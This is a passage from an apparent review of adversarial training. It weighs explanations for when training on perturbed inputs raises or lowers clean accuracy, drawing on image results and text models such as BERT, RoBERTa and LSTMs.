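Stutz and colleagues argue that the effect on accuracy depends on whether the perturbed inputs could occur in real data. They tested this with images of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, which they shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by known amounts. Ordinary PGD perturbations produced images unlike any in this set, and the closest image in the set was almost always the unperturbed original.

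They then searched for bad settings of the transformations rather than bad pixel changes. If z stands for the settings and dec(z) for the resulting image, training minimises

Σ max over ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η of L( f( dec(z + ζ) ), y ),

where ζ is the change to the settings and η its limit. Every adversarial example is still a genuine letter. This raised accuracy considerably, especially with few training images. Ordinary adversarial training needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of normal training. Raghunathan and colleagues found a similar contrast on CIFAR-10, where training on the worst of ten rotations and shifts raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%.

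For text, this theory predicts that word substitutions should help accuracy more than perturbed embeddings, because substitutions at least produce text, while perturbed embeddings generally match no words. Altinisik and colleagues found the opposite, possibly because substitutions from an attack are often too rare or awkward to count as realistic. Back-translation produces more natural text, but it didn't raise BERT's accuracy on IMDB or MR either. Its paraphrases were not adversarial, though, so a fairer test would search among natural paraphrases for those that raise the loss most.

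### Testing the explanations on text

The table gives the main predictions. The ones about pre-training are inferences based on the assumption that pre-training supplies some of the missing information and makes a network less sensitive to small changes.

| Explanation | Larger radius | More labelled data | Pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak features | Cost once the adversary can reverse them | Cost remains | Unclear |
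| Too little data | Larger cost | Smaller cost | Smaller cost |
| Wrong labels | Larger cost | Cost remains | Little effect |
| Sensitivity penalty | Gain, then cost | Smaller gain | Smaller gain |
| Realistic perturbations | Gain while inputs stay realistic | Smaller gain | Unclear |

The text results on radius best fit the sensitivity penalty explanation. Embedding PGD raised BERT's accuracy at a radius of 0.003. When Dong and colleagues instead chose the radius that best protected an LSTM, its clean accuracy on IMDB fell from 88.5% to 84.6%. The radius ablation on AG News is an exception, since it showed no clear loss of clean accuracy at any setting. Bouri and Saoud's growth bounds penalise sensitivity without an adversary, and slightly raised a convolutional network's clean accuracy. Much of the apparent conflict between image and text results may therefore come from the small radii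 that text researchers use.

The evidence on dataset size is weaker. FreeLB's largest gains with RoBERTa were on CoLA and RTE, which are small, but MRPC and STS-B are also small and gained less than a point. Based on the staircase example, small datasets should lose the most accuracy. Fine-tuning may be closer to the flat-line case, if pre-training has already arranged the representations of the texts so that a simple rule is both accurate and robust.

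Varying the size of a single dataset is a better test, but the results on images conflict. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training did worse relative to normal training as the training set grew, while Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap between the two shrank on CIFAR-10. On text, SMART's gain over multi-task training alone fell from 0.6 points with 549 SNLI examples to 0.1 with all 549,367, but on SciTail it hardly changed with training set size.

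Pre-training seems to reduce the gain from adversarial training, as the sensitivity-penalty explanation predicts. FreeLB added 1.1 points to BERT-base's GLUE score but only 0.3 to that of RoBERTa, which had much more pre-training. However, RoBERTa also had less room to improve, and its score came from an ensemble. There is less evidence that pre-training reduces the loss of accuracy, since ASCC lowered clean accuracy on IMDB by 14.7 points for BERT and by 6.0 for an LSTM. The networks in these comparisons also differ in size and design. A cleaner experiment would train the same network on the task with and without pre-training, at several perturbation radii, and compare adversarial training with an explicit gradient penalty.
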